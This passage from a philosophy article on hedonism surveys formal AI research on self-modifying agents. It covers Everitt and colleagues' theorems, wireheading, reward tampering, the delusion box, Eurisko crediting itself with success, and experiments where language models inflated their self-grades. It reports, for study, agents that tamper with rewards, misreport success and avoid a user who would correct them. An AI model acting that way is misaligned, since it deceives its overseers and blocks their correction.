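The arguments also don't favour a person's own pleasure over anyone else's. Sinhababu points out that if another person had exactly the experience he is having, it would be just as good as his. He concludes that his argument supports universal hedonism rather than egoism, and that universal hedonism leads to utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer similarly argue that evolution explains why we care most about ourselves and our relatives, whether or not we ought to, but doesn't explain away the principle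 that everyone's good matters equally. Pearce thinks that seeing oneself as the centre of the universe is an illusion, and that an ideal agent would weigh a cow's preference not to have its throat cut against a person's milder preference for a burger.

An agent who fully accepted all this would be a hedonistic utilitarian, not the self-interested agent of premise (3). She would refuse the electrode if other people would lose more pleasure than she gained. If the device worked as the surgeon says, she would probably spend her life arranging for other people to have it.

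## Formal models of agents that can alter their own reward

Premise (3) doesn't specify which standard an agent should use when its choice will change its standards, and desire theorists disagree about this. Artificial intelligence researchers study a formal version of the problem. A capable enough program might find a way to rewrite the code that sets its goals, and they have tried to prove when it would choose to do so.

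### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that acts in a series of steps. After each action it receives a percept, which is information from its surroundings. Its history is the record of its actions and percepts so far. Its utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and its policy is its rule for choosing the next action. The agent multiplies a score k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less.

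In this model, each action also selects the agent's utility function for the next step, which can be the present one or any other. Whether the agent prefers to change it depends on whether the agent scores the future by its present utility function or by its later ones, and on whether it foresees that a new utility function would change how it acts.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to changing its utility function |
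|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later utility functions | Present or later policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present utility function | Later policy | Avoids harmful changes |

Let hₖ be the history after k steps and uₖ the utility function that the agent has at step k. At the start, each agent values a plan at the expected total of these scores over all future steps:

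- Hedonistic: Σ γᵏ⁻¹ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)
- Ignorant: Σ γᵏ⁻¹ u₁(hₖ), on the assumption that it will keep its present policy
- Realistic: Σ γᵏ⁻¹ u₁(hₖ), taking account of the policies it will actually have

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. The interface sends back the position and a reward, and the program's utility at each step is the reward it has just received. Its designers want it to look for good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

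For example, suppose each step is a whole game, a win scores 1 and anything else scores 0, γ is 0.9, and the program now wins 60 per cent of its games. Honest play is then worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 × 10 = 6.

A hedonistic agent values the command at 1 × 10 = 10, because it will score every later game at 1, so it types the command. A realistic agent foresees that it will have no reason to play well once every result scores 1. If it would then win only 10 per cent of its games, including the current one, it values the command at 0.1 × 10 = 1 by its present utility function, so it declines. An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function but expects to keep winning 60 per cent of its games whatever it types. It values both options at 6, so it is indifferent and might type the command.

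The hedonistic agent would still value the command at 10 even if it knew it was about to lose nearly every game, because it would score the losses at 1 as well. So two agents can have the same information about what a change would do, and reason equally well, but still make opposite choices because they score the future differently.

### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each of these agents. For the hedonistic agent, let u′ be the utility function that always returns 1, and let π′ be a policy that selects u′ at every step. Then for any policy π and any history h,

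V(π, h) ≤ V(π′, h) = 1/(1 − γ),

where V is hedonistic value. In other words, no plan is better for a hedonistic agent than making itself completely satisfied with everything. The proof is short. No step can score more than 1, and π′ gets 1 at every step.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent starts with a policy π₁ that is optimal by its original utility function u₁. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility functions nor its beliefs about what it will perceive depend on which changes it has made to itself. Let Q(h, a) be the realistic value, by u₁, of taking action a after history h, and let πₜ be the policy the agent has at step t. Then at every step, after the history that the agent actually produces,

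Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h)).

However the agent modifies itself, it will keep acting as well by its original standard as if it had never changed. If a new policy would act worse after some percept the agent might receive, adopting it would not be optimal, because the agent could do better by keeping its old policy. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to choose the same moves faster. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually gets into, so a later policy might act badly in situations that never arise.

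This makes precise an argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who held in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to. Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy under which it does not modify itself. His result is weaker, because ignorant agents have such a policy too. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless in this way.

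The theorem shows that the woman can consistently refuse the desire machine, even though it would completely satisfy her, if she judges the operation by what she wants now and foresees how she would live after it. It doesn't show that she ought to judge it that way. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's original utility function captures what its designers want, and they measure the agent's performance by that function. They therefore acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. A desire theorist who thinks later desires count equally would reject that measure.

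### Agents that already value their reward

Under the theorem about realistic agents, an agent keeps whatever values it starts with, even if it values only its own reward. The chess program's original utility, for example, is the reward it receives. A realistic version would not replace its utility function, but it might find a second bug that makes the interface report a win after every game. Exploiting that bug would leave its utility function unchanged and bring it a reward of 1 at each step, so it would value doing so at 10, compared with 6 for honest play. Everitt and colleagues state in a footnote that their theorem does not rule this out.

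Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of tampering. They divide the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensor and an inner state, which is everything else. If an agent's utility depends only on the inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, the sensor drops out of the calculation and the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. But an agent can instead have the utility function

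u(s) = d(u′(s)),

where u′(s) is the reward that an accurate sensor would report in state s, and d is whatever the actual sensor does to that reward. This agent gets the highest possible utility by fixing the sensor so that it always reports 1. It knows exactly what it is doing, and it has not changed its goal.

A hedonist who accepts the electrode is in much the same position. She values pleasure now and will value it afterwards, so she can judge the future by her present standard and still accept the electrode. She would use the same standard to refuse an operation that made her value something other than pleasure, unless it also brought her more pleasure. The theorem is therefore no objection to the hedonist's argument for stimulation. It matters more on a preference-satisfaction account, where the operation may change what counts as success.

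Everitt and Hutter compare their two kinds of agent to people considering Nozick's experience machine. They say that an agent that maximises its reward signal would enter the machine, while one that maximises a utility function over states of the world would not. This is right if the second agent wants things other than its own experiences. But someone who wants only to have certain experiences would enter, and she too has preferences about the state of the world, since her experiences are part of it.

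They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings: accurate, reversing the sign of every reward, stuck at −3, or stuck at 3. An agent that maximised reward always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Another agent treated rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, and could take only actions after which it expected the same rewards as from an accurate sensor. In most versions of the simulation, this restricted it to states with an accurate sensor. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works as intended, but both agents could pick any permitted state, which no real system can do.

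An agent that protects its present values will protect them even if they are mistaken. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object. An ordinary reward-maximising agent uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding, then collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles to preserve its current reward function, and continues to collect rocks.

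The same paper describes an agent that scores the future by its present reward function but plans as if that function will never change. Like the ignorant agent, it does what the designers want. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it ends up collecting diamonds. The paper concludes that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the agent's goal from accidents or to let someone correct it. Similarly, a person who judged every change by her present desires would be safe from the desire machine, but she might also refuse an education that would give her better desires.

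### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau present the best-known model of false inputs in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and can rewrite each observation before it reaches the agent. The agent programs the box as part of its action. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

A reinforcement-learning agent seeks reward, so if it were fairly confident that the box exists, it would program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p a step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that the agent would get the full reward if there were no box. So the agent will use the box when p is greater than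 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values. For a chess program that wins 60 per cent of its games (r = 0.6), this threshold is about 71 per cent. If p were 80 per cent, using the box would be worth at least 0.8 a step, and not using it at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68.

An agent with a goal defined by its observations would also use the box if it could produce those observations sooner that way. An agent that tries to predict its next observation would feed itself an easily predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them.

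Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a person using drugs, except that the agent can still reason and receive information, since it only has to falsify its reward. It may have good reason to use these abilities to protect its supply of reward. In a simplified case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and so end that supply, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Pearce, by contrast, expects that creatures in uniform bliss would not last, because he thinks constant bliss would damage their judgement. The formal agent's ability to plan doesn't depend on how much reward it gets.

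Hibbard responds by basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. The agent first uses its whole history to infer what the world is probably like, then assigns utility to that inferred world. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about how they actually are, he has a motive to avoid delusions about them. Watching a film doesn't change his view of the real world, because he knows it is make-believe.

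If a hidden fact z matters to the agent, then its utility after history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose the chess program cares about winning and programs the box to show a victory. Its history includes what it did to the box, so it knows that the picture on the screen is no evidence of a win. If it still thinks it has only a 10 per cent chance of having won, its utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, although the screen shows a certain victory.

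Hibbard supports this with two worked examples but does not claim to have proved it for agents in general. His method also needs some prior assumptions about the environment. A designer who wants an agent to care about people has to describe them well enough for the agent to find them in whatever model it learns, and the agent may find nothing that matches. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard adds that the model has to be accurate. But he thinks an agent without an accurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself while trying to dry her hair.

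Everitt and colleagues (2021) add that a reward function that scores the agent's beliefs must interpret them correctly, or the agent can gain by adopting beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent might also change how it forms beliefs, which they avoid by having it evaluate the future with its current way of interpreting evidence. This safeguard would matter for Nozick's machine, whose user forgets that she plugged in. Hibbard's agent has a complete record of its actions and so knows when it has deceived itself, but a person who scored her future by what she would then believe could have a reason to want to forget.

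### Earlier predictions about intelligent machines

Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reported a consensus among researchers at the time that an intelligent machine able to predict the consequences of tampering with its own rewards would choose not to. Omohundro had described a chess machine with a counter for the games it has won. If it really values winning, it will see that increasing the counter wins no games. Yudkowsky had imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want people to die.

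Yampolskiy disagreed with the consensus, pointing out that Gandhi knows what the pill does, whereas a real agent has to work this out and will sometimes be wrong. If it has a 1 per cent chance of error in each decision about changing itself, and the errors are independent, it has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in its first hundred decisions. Yampolskiy imagined a machine making trillions of decisions a second, which would make such an error almost at once. This exaggerates the danger, since few of those decisions would be about its own goals, and the machine could refuse any change it did not understand. But he was right that an agent can misjudge a change, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the agent knows what each change will do. They list removing this assumption as future work.

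Yampolskiy also suggested that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall goal was to fulfil goals in general. It could then exchange its present goals for easier ones. This objection is less convincing. Gandhi wants people to live, which is different from wanting to get whatever he wants. An agent with that more general desire would have a reason to make itself easy to satisfy, as hedonistic agents do, but the argument doesn't show that an agent would acquire this desire by learning how it works.

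Yampolskiy found only two historical examples of machines doing something like altering their own reward. Both came from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found that it had stopped. It had changed its rules so that making no errors was worth as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule appeared that only added its own name to the list of rules responsible for each success, and it soon had a very high rating. Lenat responded by putting the code that evaluated success where Eurisko could not change it.

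### Language models that grade themselves

Experiments on language models now provide some evidence. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. After each of the 500 training rounds, they adjusted the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

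One experiment compared three setups. In the first, the reward was an external score for the model's answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The second and third setups used the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade controlled the reward.

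The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not. So Llama greatly overrated its summaries even when its grade did not affect the reward, and control over the reward widened the gap by about 0.37. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20 when the grade was the reward.

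Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it still got about 75 per cent of the answers right. Africa and Ting conclude that a model can learn to do a task and to exaggerate its success at the same time.

They had predicted the inflation with a simple proof. If an agent can always give itself a reward of 1, and honest work brings at most r, which is less than 1, then cheating now is better by at least 1 − r, however the agent discounts the future. If the best honest reward is 0.6, the advantage is at least 0.4. The experiment shows that a model can learn this strategy through ordinary training, at least when it only requires writing a high number. Larger models might resist the strategy or use it less obviously.

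This is evidence about what rewards reinforce, but only weak evidence about what an agent with full understanding would choose. Training made high grades more frequent, and it could do this even if neither model represented where its reward came from. Unlike the agents in the theorems, the models did not choose between their present goals and later ones, which makes them more like Olds's rats than Omohundro's chess machine in this respect.

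### Applying the models to people

The word "hedonistic" is likely to mislead readers who know it from philosophy. Everitt and colleagues use it for an agent that scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. That agent might care about chess, paperclips or world peace, and need not care about pleasure at all. Its closest human equivalent is the patient who accepts the desire machine because she will approve of everything afterwards. A philosophical hedonist has one fixed standard, pleasure, so she can be what these models call a realistic agent.

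A utility function also determines what an agent chooses, which makes it different from a theory of well-being. It can include things that do the agent no good, as Gandhi's does, so a realistic agent's refusal of the electrode would not show that the electrode was bad for it.

The theory applies most directly to people in explaining how someone can refuse a change that she would later welcome. Hibbard uses it to explain why he does not become addicted to methamphetamine. He expects that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and relationships, which he cares about now. He doesn't have to deny that the drug would feel good, or that he would want it once addicted.

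People don't fit the theorem's assumptions very well, though. It assumes that changing oneself affects the world only through one's later actions. But other people react to a person's character as well as her actions, and Everitt and colleagues (2021) mention that an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The theorem also assumes that an agent doesn't care how it came to have its goals, while many people would mind if a surgeon had installed theirs. Finally, a realistic agent always does what it calculates to be best, but no single utility function seems to describe Portenoy's patient, who kept changing her mind about her stimulator.

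In these models, reward is a number that the agent or its training procedure is set up to increase, and a high reward need not involve any feeling. Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, and saw no reason to think that a machine would suffer when it lost points. Llama's reward of 0.95 measures how highly it graded its own summaries. A hedonist would need a separate reason to think that the model felt pleasure before counting that reward as good for it.
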